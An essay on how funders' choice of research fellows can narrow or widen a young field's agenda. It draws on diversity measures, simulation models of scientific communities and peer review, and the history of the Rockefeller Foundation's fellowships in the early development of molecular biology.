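# How Funders' Choice of Fellows Shapes the Research Agenda of a Young Field

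## What fellowships select for, and how to tell whether an agenda has narrowed

A research fellowship is a competitive award that pays a person to do research for a fixed period, usually a few years. Governments, academies, charities and companies offer fellowships, mostly at points where people drop out of research, such as after a doctorate, during a move between countries, or before they run their own group. In a very new field, fellowships also supply a good share of the researchers, who bring their own questions with them. A funder that chooses fellows is therefore also choosing some of what the field will study, whether or not it intends to.

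A field's research agenda is the set of questions and methods its members work on, and the share of effort each receives. Funders' early choices of fellows might narrow or widen that agenda. Finding out which requires knowing how funders choose fellows, how those choices affect the agenda, and how to measure the agenda's breadth.

### Fellowships and project grants

*Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) describes grants in general as upfront payments for research whose results nobody can specify ahead of time. A project grant usually pays for the equipment, materials and team needed for a piece of work, while a fellowship mainly pays for one person's time. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, says the typical early-career fellowship lasts three to eight years and pays the holder's salary at a university, leaving them free to pursue research.

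In practice, fellowships and grants overlap. Obando, Adewusi and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape Review of Research and Innovation Fellowship Offers*, catalogued 197 schemes in six countries for UKRI, the British public research funder. They had trouble deciding what to count because many fellowships also pay research expenses and tie the holder to a defined project, while many grants pay part of the lead scientist's salary. The most reliable sign of a fellowship was that it helps someone through a hard transition, such as the step from supervised to independent research. Their catalogue leaves out support for doctoral study and anything shorter than six months. Newcomers often enter a young field through those awards, so a study of young fields has to count them as fellowships.

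Fellowships matter most when a field is small, partly because of arithmetic. Twenty new fellows joining a field of 60 make up a quarter of the enlarged field. If they joined a field of 6,000, they would make up a third of one percent, and hardly anybody would notice what they worked on. Rejection also does more harm in a small field. Obando and colleagues found several major funders, often with overlapping schemes, in most of the countries they studied; the exception was the Netherlands, where a single body dominates. Funding in a young field tends to be even more concentrated. If there are only one or two funders, an applicant they turn down may have nowhere else to go.

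Azoulay and Li cite Myers (2020), which suggests that established scientists seldom change topic for a modest sum, and that money for a new area has more effect when given to younger scientists.

### Three rules for choosing

Person-based selection means choosing fellows for their ability and promise, regardless of the topic they propose. The panel judges applicants by their degrees, publications, references and perhaps an interview.

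Programme-fit selection means choosing fellows because their topic or method suits the funder's plan. For example, Germany's academic exchange service offers a fellowship for work related to green hydrogen, so it would not select an excellent chemist who has no interest in hydrogen.

In mentor-based selection, supervisors choose fellows for projects in the supervisors' own areas. The funder therefore settles most of the agenda when it picks the supervisors, and it may not think of that as a decision about the agenda.

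Each selection rule has a rough counterpart among the types of American graduate funding described by the AAU, an association of research universities. An individual fellowship is the closest to person-based selection because the student can take it to any university. A training grant suits selection for programme fit because it goes to a department, which chooses the students and can use the money to build a programme in an emerging field. A research assistantship is mentor-based almost by definition because the money comes from a professor's own grant.

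Azoulay and Li similarly distinguish top-down programmes, in which the funder sets priorities and then invites applications, from bottom-up ones, in which priorities emerge from what applicants propose. They prefer top-down funding when the funder can specify the output it wants, and bottom-up funding when it lacks the information to identify the promising areas. This test is hard to apply to someone trying to found a field, because such a funder knows that it wants the field to exist but often has little idea which of its questions will lead to useful results.

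Fellowships may also select on criteria other than the ones they announce. Most of the schemes that Obando and colleagues examined use ordinary grant review, in which two or three outside experts report and a panel then decides. The experts usually read a proposal, so their view of its topic can affect their judgment of the applicant. A scheme that advertises for talent can therefore end up favoring applicants who fit its reviewers' idea of good work.

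### How a rule reaches the agenda

Admission is the shortest route. A selection effect is a change in the agenda that comes from who is let in, with nobody changing their mind. Suppose that applicants split evenly between two topics, but that experiments in one topic take weeks and in the other take years. Applicants from the quick topic will have longer publication lists. A panel that counts publications will fill most of its places from the quick topic, and its members may honestly believe that topic never entered into it. (Formal models work out how far such an effect can go when it repeats over generations.)

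Applicants sort themselves before any panel meets. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering both run fellowships for exchange with industry, but British researchers see the Royal Society as a home for basic science and the Academy as closer to applied work. According to Obando and colleagues, that perception influences where people apply, and so what kind of research each scheme supports.

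A steering effect is a change in the agenda that comes from people altering their plans to win or keep support. In *Governing Science*, a review of how science policy shapes research content, the sociologists Gläser and Laudel (2016) describe two responses to a funder's priorities. Some researchers move their work towards what they expect the funder to like. Others engage in window dressing, rewriting the proposal but carrying on much as before. Distinguishing the two requires looking at the researchers' later work, since their applications don't show which they will do. The prospect of renewal prolongs the pressure, because a fellow who needs a second term has reason to produce work that the funder will recognise as success.

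Training works more slowly. A fellow who spends two years in a laboratory learns its instruments, its standards for a good result and its list of open problems, and can keep working from them for decades after the funding ends. The fellow's views do change here, through teaching and habit rather than a wish to please the funder. Mentor-based programmes rely on training more than other programmes do, because the supervisor who chooses the fellow also does the teaching.

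A university that cannot yet judge work in a young field may also hire someone because they hold a fellowship it has heard of. Gläser and Laudel note that prestigious grants can be associated with career success even where they are not associated with better research. Employers who rely on fellowships in this way repeat the funder's choice without examining it, and the people they hire will sit on later panels.

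### Concentration and the effective number of topics

Concentration, the opposite of diversity, means that a few topics take most of the effort. Counting topics is a poor way to detect concentration, because a field with 97 people on one topic and one person on each of three others still has four topics.

The effective number of topics corrects for this. Take each topic's share of the effort, square it, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

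$$N = \frac{1}{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_K^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of the first topic, and $K$ is the number of topics. The sum of squares is the chance that two fellows drawn at random, with the same person allowed to come up twice, work on the same topic.

If a programme has 20 fellows spread evenly across four topics, each topic's share is 0.25, the squared shares add up to 0.25, and the effective number of topics (one divided by that sum) is 4. If 14 fellows work on one topic and two on each of the others, the squared shares are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.52, and the effective number is about 1.9. The programme still covers four topics, but it is slightly more concentrated than one split evenly between two.

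Ecologists have long used the measure to express how many species a forest effectively holds. The ecologist Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* (2006) that only an effective number should be called a diversity. Sixteen equally common species should count as twice as diverse as eight. Their effective numbers are 16 and 8, but the raw indices that ecologists often quote do not keep that proportion. Economists call the sum of squared shares the Herfindahl index, and *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026) uses it to track how evenly Estonia's research funding is spread across capabilities.

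A rival version starts from Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain one would be about the topic of a randomly drawn fellow. It multiplies each share by its natural logarithm, adds up the results, reverses the sign and takes the exponential. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) uses this version for the topics that news readers follow. Squaring gives extra weight to the biggest topics, while the entropy version weighs each topic exactly by its frequency, so the two disagree whenever one topic dominates:

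| Fellows on each of four topics | Effective number, from squared shares | Effective number, from entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 8, 4, 4, 4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 14, 2, 2, 2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 17, 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 20, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Figures in one column are not comparable with figures in the other. Unless a source states otherwise, "effective number" means the version calculated from squared shares.

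A small cohort can look narrow by chance. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) found that the number of a scientist's publications accounted for about half of the variation in measured topic breadth, so it compared each scientist with the breadth expected for that number of publications. Cohorts of fellows need the same correction. If a funder picked 20 fellows at random from a large pool spread evenly over four topics, some topics would usually get more fellows than others, and the effective number of topics would average about 3.5. With only four fellows, it would average about 2.5. A score of 3.4 for a cohort of 20 is therefore not evidence of a narrow panel, but a score of 1.9 is far lower than chance would normally produce.

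The list of topics matters even more. If every topic splits into two equal halves, the effective number doubles, a property that Jost counts in its favour. But this also means that whoever draws up the list can strongly affect the result. If the 14 fellows on the dominant topic fall into seven pairs, each on a different problem, counting each problem as a topic gives the cohort ten topics of two fellows each. Its effective number then rises from 1.9 to 10, although the fellows' work has not changed. Comparisons between years or programmes are therefore useful only when both use the same list. The formula also treats all topics as equally different from one another, and it does not measure the quality of the work.

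### Whose agenda

Whether an agenda has narrowed depends on whether we look at one fellow, one programme, one field, or science as a whole. Jost imagines two bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, that each have 50 equally common species and share none. Each community has a diversity of 50, and the two together have 100. By the same reasoning, two funders that each support a single topic have an effective number of topics of 1 each, and of 2 together if their topics differ and their budgets are equal. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), a study of education research funded by the US National Science Foundation, therefore measures the breadth of single proposals separately from the range of topics that each division of the agency covers.

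The same funding can narrow a field while broadening the discipline around it, so a critic inside the field and a defender outside it can both be right. Suppose a discipline has 1,000 researchers. Ten established topics have 96 people each, and a new field of 40 people is spread evenly over four topics of its own. The effective number of topics is 4 for the new field and 10.8 for the discipline. A funder then pays for 20 newcomers, all on one of the four new topics, so its own portfolio is as narrow as possible. The new field's effective number falls from 4 to 3 because half its members now work on one topic. The discipline's rises to 11.1 because the money went to a topic that few people were working on.

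Even that verdict assumes that the 20 newcomers would otherwise have left research. A different counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme or under another selection rule, can reverse it. If they had joined the new field anyway, five to each topic, the discipline would have reached 11.2, and the programme would have narrowed the discipline slightly as well as the field. If they had gone into the established topics, two to each, the discipline would have stayed at 10.8.

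Measuring whether an agenda has narrowed therefore means looking at other funders too. Azoulay and Li urge funders to see their awards as part of a larger social portfolio and to look for "white spaces", areas that have attracted little money or attention. They warn that an area may be empty because it lacks support or because it lacks promise, and that the two are hard to tell apart because neglect itself prevents progress. The dataset described in *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* (2026) can be used to check how many funders support a given domain. This check matters most where one funder dominates. Azoulay and Li recount that for years the US National Institutes of Health put most of its Alzheimer's money behind the hypothesis that clumps of the protein fragment beta-amyloid cause the disease. Rival explanations were underfunded, and drugs based on the favoured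 one repeatedly failed.

Concentration can help a field, because scientists who work on the same problem learn from one another, and a new field may need a group of them in one place before it makes progress. But it can also lead several teams to race for the same result. Which effect is stronger depends on the field and cannot be determined from the effective number.

### What each kind of evidence can show

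Formal models show what a selection rule would do to a field whose members behave as the model assumes. They can establish that an effect is possible, but not how large it is in a real field. Archives preserve officers' letters, budgets and reasons for rejections, and historians of molecular biology and cognitive science have used them to trace whom a funder paid and why. But historians can't observe how the same field would have developed under different funding choices, and the fields they study are mostly ones that succeeded. Records of selection panels show what reviewers reward, but they don't cover what happens after the decision.

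Studies that compare funded with unfunded researchers come closer to showing cause and effect, provided that the two groups were alike to begin with. If the winners were stronger applicants, they would have done better even without the money. Azoulay and Li rank random assignment as the best remedy, followed by comparing applicants just above a funding cutoff with those just below it, or matching people on education, field and past output. These methods usually estimate the effect on a typical person, which may be a poor guide to the effect on the agenda. If a fellow publishes an idea that a rejected rival would have published a year later, the fellowship has changed the fellow's career without changing the field. Azoulay and Li suggest comparing whole fields instead, though a young field may have few close matches.

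Gläser and Laudel find the same gap. Interviews can show that individual researchers changed direction, but not whether those changes add up to a larger shift. National statistics show the total change without explaining its causes.

Trials of lotteries and other selection rules can isolate the effect of the rule, but they help answer the question of breadth only if the funder records what people went on to study as well as how much they published. Current fellowships in AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend) and in cooperative AI (research on how AI systems and people can cooperate, and on the risks when many AI systems interact) offer more direct evidence, because anyone can compute an effective number of topics from the lists of fellows and projects. Using that number to judge selection also requires the topics of unsuccessful applicants,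 and Azoulay and Li complain that funders of every kind rarely keep track of them.

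## Models of how choosing people can shift a field without changing minds

Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Many expected the drugs to save lives, because an irregular heartbeat sets off most heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard tested whether patients on the drugs lived longer, which took years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth, counted irregular heartbeats instead, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded Morganroth and others who used this quicker measure. These researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and advised the American drug regulator, and their measure became standard even among cardiologists with no industry money. Then a large randomised trial, published in 1989, found that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people,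 and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, point out that Morganroth held the same views before and after the companies paid him. The companies picked people whose methods already suited them and didn't fund the rest. To check whether this selection alone could mislead a field, Holman and Bruner simulated one in which no researcher could be corrupted.

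### An honest field that reaches the wrong answer

The modeled field has 20 researchers and two options, giving patients the drug or withholding it. Withholding it is better, with a success rate of 50% against 45% for the drug. In each round, every researcher runs experiments on whichever option they believe is better, starting with between 50 and 100 experiments a round. They share the results with their contacts, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

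Researchers also differ in method. The simulation gives each one personal success rates, drawn at random from around the true rates, so a researcher whose method favors the drug might see it succeed 49% of the time. The more these rates vary between researchers, the more diverse the field's methods are.

Each round, there is a 2% chance that a researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer's beliefs and productivity are random, but they copy an existing researcher's method, and they are more likely to copy researchers who run more experiments. Holman and Bruner reason that prominent scientists train more of the next generation.

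The company then funds every researcher whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. The grant pays for extra experiments, 20 per round in one version of the model and 100 in another.

Suppose a newly hired researcher copies the method of one of 19 others, with a chance proportional to the number of experiments each one runs. Each runs 75 experiments a round, and the company likes the methods of five of them. The chance of copying one of those five is 5 in 19, or 26%. If the company pays each of the five for another 100 experiments, they run 875 of the field's 1,925 experiments, and the chance rises to 45%. The five also produce much more of the evidence that everybody else reads, so their colleagues, who update honestly on it, come to think better of the drug. Beliefs do change in this model, but only in response to evidence,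 and the company never alters anybody's method.

Even small grants noticeably lowered the share of researchers who settled on the better option, and larger grants lowered it further. If all the researchers used the same method, the company had nothing to select, so its money made no difference.

In Holman and Bruner's model, adding a public funder that supported the most productive researchers made the problem worse, because the company's money had already made its favoured researchers more productive. The public funder helped only when it ignored industry-funded experiments in judging productivity. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) argue in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* that real funders would struggle to do this because researchers' disclosures of industry money are seriously flawed.

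Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also doubt that a company could know each researcher's bias in advance, as the original model assumes. In their model, the company starts without this knowledge and uses a learning algorithm to choose whom to fund, based on the results of scientists it has already funded. The company could still pull the field of 100 scientists towards the wrong answer, and did so more easily when their methods varied more. When a second funder gave out money at random, the company needed greater variation in methods to succeed.

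A charity with no profit motive could set off the same process by selecting fellows for programme fit with the best of intentions. The outcome would depend on whether its favoured method was any good. The worry is greatest where one interested party has several kinds of influence at once. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes this situation in research on the effects of social media and AI, where the companies that might face regulation pay for much of the work and also control the data.

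### Why success can breed caution

A field can also drift when no funder wants a particular answer. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated 100 laboratories, about half doing cautious work and half doing risky work. Cautious labs succeed in 80% of rounds and earn one unit of credit each time, representing rewards such as citations, prizes and reputation. Risky labs, each with its own success rate, succeed less often but earn more when they do, from 2 to 20 units depending on the run. After every round one lab closes, usually an old one. A student from a lab with a lot of credit founds its replacement, which does the same type of work as the student's former lab.

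In one of O'Connor's settings, risky labs took over the simulated fields as often as cautious ones did. About a third of risky labs there never succeed, the average risky lab succeeds in 5% of rounds, and the best possible one succeeds in 18%. If a risky success is worth 10 units, the average risky lab gains about 0.5 units a round, compared with 0.8 for a cautious lab and 1.8 for the best possible risky lab. Risky labs can still spread because only labs near the top place students. Fiercer competition helped the risky labs, contrary to the philosopher Kyle Stanford's suggestion that severe competition for posts makes science more conservative.

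In this model, training pulls a field towards caution when success at risky work is hard to pass on to students. O'Connor's example is an economist who refines models of household bargaining. A reasonably bright student can go on refining them, but Einstein's student probably can't repeat Einstein's successes. With a payoff of 7 units, the best risky lab earns about 1.3 a round. If its student inherits the same success rate, the lineage keeps beating the cautious labs. If the student has to start a new gamble, their expected earnings drop to about 0.4, while every cautious lab's student still earns 0.8. In O'Connor's simulations, cautious labs tended to dominate when risky success was hard to pass on, and did worse the more of it students inherited.

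This matters for mentor-based fellowships, where the supervisors' students become the next cohort. Supervisors with a reliable, teachable method will produce fellows with good records, who will then look like strong candidates to supervise. Rewarding bold successes more helps less if supervisors' boldness doesn't pass to their students. A cautious field could still do safe work on many topics, and O'Connor's model does not track topics. The model also leaves out young researchers' need to publish quickly to get a job, which O'Connor notes could favour safer projects.

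### A small preference in a growing field

Both simulated fields stay the same size and replace members slowly. In O'Connor's model, one lab in 100 is replaced each round, and Holman and Bruner's field loses a member about once every 50 rounds. In a young field, by contrast, newcomers can outnumber the existing members within a few years.

Suppose a field divides evenly between two approaches, A and B, and a panel accepts applicants from A at 1.5 times the rate of applicants from B. It might take 30 of every 100 from A and 20 of every 100 from B. The panel needn't care about the approaches at all; perhaps A just produces papers faster. Assume also that applicants mirror the current field, so that if 55% of the field works on A, 55% of applicants do too. If $p$ is A's share of the field, A's share of the successful applicants is

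$$s = \frac{1.5p}{1.5p + (1-p)}$$

and if newcomers make up a fraction $m$ of the field after the round, A's new share of the field is

$$p' = (1-m)\,p + m\,s$$

In the first round $p$ is 0.5, so $s$ is 0.75 divided by 1.25, or 60%. If newcomers replace a tenth of the field, and the people who leave come evenly from both approaches, A's share becomes 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 60% = 51%. If the field doubles, half its members are new and A's share becomes 55%. If everyone is new, it becomes 60%. The next round starts from those figures:

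| A's share after round | Newcomers are a tenth of the field | Field doubles | Everyone replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 2 | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 53% | 64% | 77% |
| 4 | 54% | 69% | 84% |
| 5 | 55% | 73% | 88% |

In the last column, which shows complete replacement, the ratio of A to B is multiplied by 1.5 each round, so after five rounds it is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. The effective number of approaches starts at 2 and ends at 1.98 in the slow field, 1.66 in the doubling field and 1.26 in the field with complete replacement.

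The panel's preference is the same in every column. At the slow rate, A would need about 26 rounds to reach 73%, which it reaches in five rounds when the field doubles each round. So a mild bias that could be harmless in cardiology could be decisive in a field with 60 members, and the funder of the small field would have only a few rounds to notice it.

The predicted drift depends heavily on the assumption that applicants mirror the field, which is plausible where students apply to work on what their teachers work on. If applicants were instead always half from A and half from B, newcomers would always be 60% A, and A's share of the field could never go above 60%. After five rounds, A would have 54% of the slow field instead of 55%, and just under 60% of the doubling field instead of 73%. Applicants might even lean towards B because it has become less crowded, which would slow the drift further.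 To judge how worried to be, a funder therefore needs to know who applies as well as whom the panel accepts.

### The case for spreading effort

A field that drifts to 88% A has lost something only if B should have had more people than it got. Philosophers have argued for decades about how a scientific community should divide itself among rival approaches. Kitcher (1990) set the terms of this debate in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* by observing that the approach each scientist thinks most promising may not be the one they should all pursue.

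Suppose ten researchers can attack a problem by two methods. If all ten use the stronger method, they have a 60% chance of solving it. If only seven use it, they still have a 56% chance, because the last few people add little, and the other three have a 20% chance with the weaker method. If the two efforts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.44 × 0.80, or about 65%. The group does better by splitting, even though each member would choose the stronger method if they considered only which was likelier to work.

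Kitcher argued that ambition can solve this problem. If all ten researchers use the stronger method, each has a 6% chance of getting the credit. Someone who switches to the weaker method and has a 10% chance of solving the problem alone would have about a 7% chance of getting the credit, assuming that either effort is equally likely to finish first if both succeed. Scientists who want recognition can therefore spread out more sensibly than scientists who only want the truth. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He sees this rule as a way of allocating researchers among programmes to benefit society as much as possible, given that making the same discovery twice is worth little more than making it once.

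I would not rely on scientists moving to less crowded methods to correct a funder's choices. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg relaxed the idealised assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models and found that under some conditions the results reversed. Switching methods also takes time and effort. For this reason, Viola argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (2015) that the division of labour depends on institutions as well as on scientists' own choices, with training and recruitment especially important. A fellow who has spent three years learning one technique is unlikely to move to another because it has become slightly less crowded. If so, much of the division happens when people enter the field, which is when fellowship panels select them.

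Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, pictured a research topic as a map on which each point is a way of studying it, similar approaches lie close together, and height stands for how significant the results would be. Simulated scientists move around the map looking for high ground. Some ignore what others have found, "followers" move towards approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid those approaches. Mavericks explored new parts of the map and stimulated followers to do more, so Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of the two is ideal for many research topics.

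Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argued that this conclusion rested on errors and that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. Other critics changed the model's map, which is smooth and lets scientists move only to neighbouring points. Real research topics may have many separate peaks, and people sometimes jump to distant points. Thoma (2015) allowed such jumps and still found that innovative researchers can help the whole community. Having some mavericks may well be beneficial, but the 2009 model is weak evidence for this and can't support recommending a particular proportion of them.

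Zollman's model, which Holman and Bruner later adapted, has the same two options and the same honest researchers but no company. His main example was stomach ulcers, which doctors had attributed to either excess acid or bacteria. By the middle of the twentieth century they had largely dropped the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right for most ulcers. In the model, researchers who see everybody's results quickly can all abandon a good option after a run of unlucky results, and then nobody is left to test it again. Researchers who see fewer results, or who start out with stubborn opinions, keep both options alive for longer. But Zollman (2010), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that limited information and stubbornness together keep a field divided indefinitely. He concluded that diversity should last long enough for researchers to test both options properly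 and then end. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to cooperative teams in general and argues that many known ways of improving group decisions work by delaying agreement.

### When to concentrate

These arguments also imply that a funder should sometimes put nearly everyone on one approach. In the ten-researcher example, splitting is better because the last three people add only four percentage points to the stronger method's chance of success. If that method needs a large team, so that seven people have only a 40% chance, splitting gives 1 − 0.60 × 0.80, or 52%, which is worse than the 60% from keeping everyone together. This may be true of a new field that needs a shared instrument or dataset before anyone can make progress. Funders of such fields often say they need a "critical mass". They are sometimes right,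 but they should be able to explain which additional people would make the difference and why.

In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2017) extended the landscape model and found that a mixture of research styles, and researchers learning from one another, helped only when the problems were hard enough. A field can therefore be uniform when its problems are easy, and Zollman's argument supports moving people onto one approach once the evidence clearly favours it.

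Diversity can even be a weakness. In Holman and Bruner's model, a field with more varied methods was less likely to settle on the better option even without the company, and the company's money could sway the field only because there were different methods to choose between. I still wouldn't want a uniform field, because if its method is bad, it has no way to discover that. But the model suggests that a funder who widens a field's methods should also pay attention to who else is selecting from them.

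### Peer review against a lottery

All the arguments for spreading effort assume that scientists decide what to work on. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2017), Avin objects that a scientist whose grant runs out may be unable to continue, so the funder decides much of the division of labour. He added a funder to Weisberg and Muldoon's map. Scientists hold grants for two to seven years. When a grant ends, its holder moves to the best neighbouring project and applies again, competing with new applicants who appear at random places on the map. The funder picks the winners, and the simulation adds up the significance of all projects completed over 50 years.

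Avin compared several funding rules. In one, an all-knowing funder picks the most significant projects. No real funder can do this, so the rule serves as a benchmark. The "best visible" rule represents peer review. The funder picks the highest-rated projects, but reviewers can judge only those within two steps of something the field has already tried. Another rule is a pure lottery, and under the "old boys" rule the funder keeps funding the original scientists. Under "triage", the funder spends half the money on the best visible projects and gives out the other half by lottery among projects that reviewers can't judge.

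The choice of funding rule mattered less on small maps. On large maps, with about 10,000 or more possible projects, the lottery and triage both did significantly better than peer review, which kept sending people back to familiar hills. This hurt most in the version of the model where significance changes over time. In that version, finishing a project uses up its value, and a major discovery makes nearby projects less novel and opens a new hill elsewhere. With these changes included, the lottery did about as well as the all-knowing funder on large maps.

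The result depends on how far reviewers can see. Avin set this range at two steps, partly because Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found that reviewers' scores fell sharply for proposals in which more than 70% of the key terms were new. The lottery beat peer review when the range was two or three steps. Peer review improved as the range grew, but triage still beat it at four or five steps. Avin's case for randomness is therefore strongest where reviewers know least, as is likely in young fields.

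There are two reasons for caution in applying this to fellowships. Avin explicitly excludes funders who choose people rather than projects, and his scientists are all equally able, so a panel that is good at spotting talent gets no credit for it. The other reason seems to me more important. New applicants in his model come from anywhere on the map, which is why a lottery explores. If applicants mirror the field, as in the 1.5-times example, a lottery stops the drift but can't undo it. A field that is 73% A when the lottery starts will stay at about 73%. (The evidence from real lotteries comes later, with the trials of other selection rules.)

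### Breadth can survive unequal funding

In a more recent simulation, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Utopia*, used language models to play thousands of researchers, who choose topics, write proposals, review one another's papers and leave when their money runs out. Some are "explorers", who favour distant topics, some are "exploiters", who stay close to their earlier work, and some are "cautious explorers", who move often but not far.

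Fields with many explorers started out broad and then narrowed. After ten years, 41% of explorers were still active, against about 53% of the other two groups, because explorers' papers were harder to publish and they won less funding. Over the decade, fields made up mostly of cautious explorers kept the widest spread of topics. If this holds for real fellowships, admitting adventurous people does little to broaden a field unless someone keeps funding them after the first award.

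In three simulated worlds of 5,000 researchers, funding became much more unequal over ten years, but research topics remained varied. The Gini index of funding, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, rose from about 0.04 to 0.36. All 53 research directions still had active researchers at the end. New choices of direction were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 25 to 29 directions, as measured by the entropy-based effective number. So a funder can concentrate its money on a few people without narrowing the agenda, at least if those people work on different things.

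I would put limited weight on these results. Jin and colleagues' model lets funders penalise applicants who stray from their earlier work, but they set the penalty to zero in the runs they report, so the results do not cover a conservative funder. The simulated scientists are also language models, which may not react to rejection or a lost grant as people would.

### What no simulation can settle

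O'Connor describes such models as "how-possibly" explanations. How much a real field would shift depends on quantities whose values the modellers had to choose. Holman and Bruner assume that newcomers copy productive researchers' methods exactly. If people often abandon their supervisor's method within a few years, the effect will be much weaker. The ratio of 1.5 in the worked example is invented. A funder could estimate its own ratio from the topics of accepted and rejected applicants, if it kept a record of those topics.

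The loss from narrowing is even harder to estimate. Avin can add up the significance of every project in his simulations because he defined it himself. In a real field, nobody knows what the projects that were never done would have found, so the simulations can't show that a particular funder's choices caused a loss.

The models also start with a fixed list of options, such as two drug decisions or 53 research directions. Most don't let the number of researchers grow either. Jin and colleagues do add researchers every year, but they do so to study reviewers' workload. A fellowship programme in a very new field may bring in people with questions nobody had listed, and it may be the reason the field has enough people to survive. A model that starts with an existing field cannot be used to weigh that benefit against the narrowing.

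## Rockefeller fellowships and the making of molecular biology

Between the world wars, the Rockefeller Foundation, a charity that the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller founded in 1913, chose which scientists to support in two different ways. From 1919 it paid for postdoctoral fellowships and let committees of scientists choose the fellows for their ability. From 1932 Warren Weaver, the mathematician who ran its natural sciences division, funded work that fitted his plan to apply the methods of physics and chemistry to living things. Weaver coined the term "molecular biology" for this work in 1938, and the field of that name came to dominate the life sciences. Historians know a good deal about the Foundation's motives because it kept its officers' letters and its critics' objections, but they disagree about whether Weaver's funding caused the field to emerge.

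### Fellows chosen for their promise

The Foundation's trustees did not want to pick scientists themselves. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Foundation Contributions to Physics Research*, a venture into industrial relations had brought them bad publicity, and they thought that neither they nor their officers knew enough science to judge proposals. So in 1919 they gave money to the National Research Council, which the National Academy of Sciences had created during the First World War to organise American science, and left the choice of fellows to the Council's committees. Kohler points out in *The Management of Science*, a history drawn from the Foundation's archives, that this let the Foundation help individuals without appearing partial.

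The Foundation still decided which sciences were eligible. Its first grant, $500,000 over five years, covered only physics and chemistry, and the 1919 fellows were six physicists and seven chemists. Money for the medical sciences followed in 1922 and for the biological sciences in 1923, according to the National Academies' *An Historical View*. By December 1937, the National Research Council's brochure inviting applications, *National Research Fellowships in the Natural Sciences for 1938-1939* (1937), listed 13 open fields, including forestry, anthropology and psychology.

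Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent training and were usually under 35. A sponsor "of high professional standing" had to nominate each one, and at least two referees had to vouch for the applicant's record, originality, judgment, enthusiasm and personality. Applicants also had to outline a research plan, so the board knew their topics, but the brochure gives no field priority. Fellows could not ordinarily stay at the institution where they had done most of their earlier work.

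The brochure names the 32 fellows then in post. Here they are beside everyone who held one of the Council's natural science fellowships between 1919 and 1949:

| Field | Fellows, 1919–49 | Fellows, 1937–38 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 229 | 6 |
| Physics | 196 | 9 |
| Zoology | 164 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 126 | 6 |
| Botany | 112 | 3 |
| Psychology | 93 | 2 |
| Agriculture | 41 | 0 |
| Anthropology | 27 | 0 |
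| Astronomy | 16 | 0 |
| Geology and geography | 15 | 2 |
| Forestry | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 1,027 | 32 |
| Effective number of fields | 6.7 | 5.5 |

For 1937–38, the squares of the seven counts add up to 186, so the figure is 32² ÷ 186, or 5.5. A random draw of 32 people from the 1919–49 mix would average a little under 6, so this cohort was about as broad as expected by chance. The figure also depends on the headings. The brochure puts an astronomer under physics and a student of fossil vertebrates under geology, although its list of open fields included both astronomy and palaeontology. Counting those two people under their own fields raises the figure to 6.1.

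The fellows look much less varied within each field. Six of the nine physicists worked on atomic nuclei, fundamental particles or isotopes, which were fashionable subjects in 1930s physics. All six chemists did physical chemistry, and at least four of them measured the structure of molecules from spectra or electron scattering. None did organic chemistry, even though Roger Adams, a leading organic chemist, sat on the five-member board. One cohort is a small sample, but a panel that picks the best people in each discipline will tend to pick them from its strongest areas at the time. Weaver complained in 1936 that American organic chemistry was weak, just where his own programme needed it most.

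These awards mattered because there were few new doctorates. The Council made an average of 57 awards a year, while American universities granted only 615 doctorates in all subjects in 1920, according to Kohler, in *A Policy for the Advancement of Science*. Many fellows also went on to train others. Of the 1,359 people who held a Council fellowship between 1919 and 1949, including 332 in the medical sciences, 866 were teaching in 1950.

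### The same few laboratories

The rule against staying put meant that fellows had to leave the laboratories that had trained them, but most of them moved to the same few universities. According to the National Academies' count of where fellows worked between 1919 and 1938, the top hosts were Harvard with 218, Princeton with 117, Chicago with 105 and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) with 93. These four account for 56% of the placements at the 14 leading host universities.

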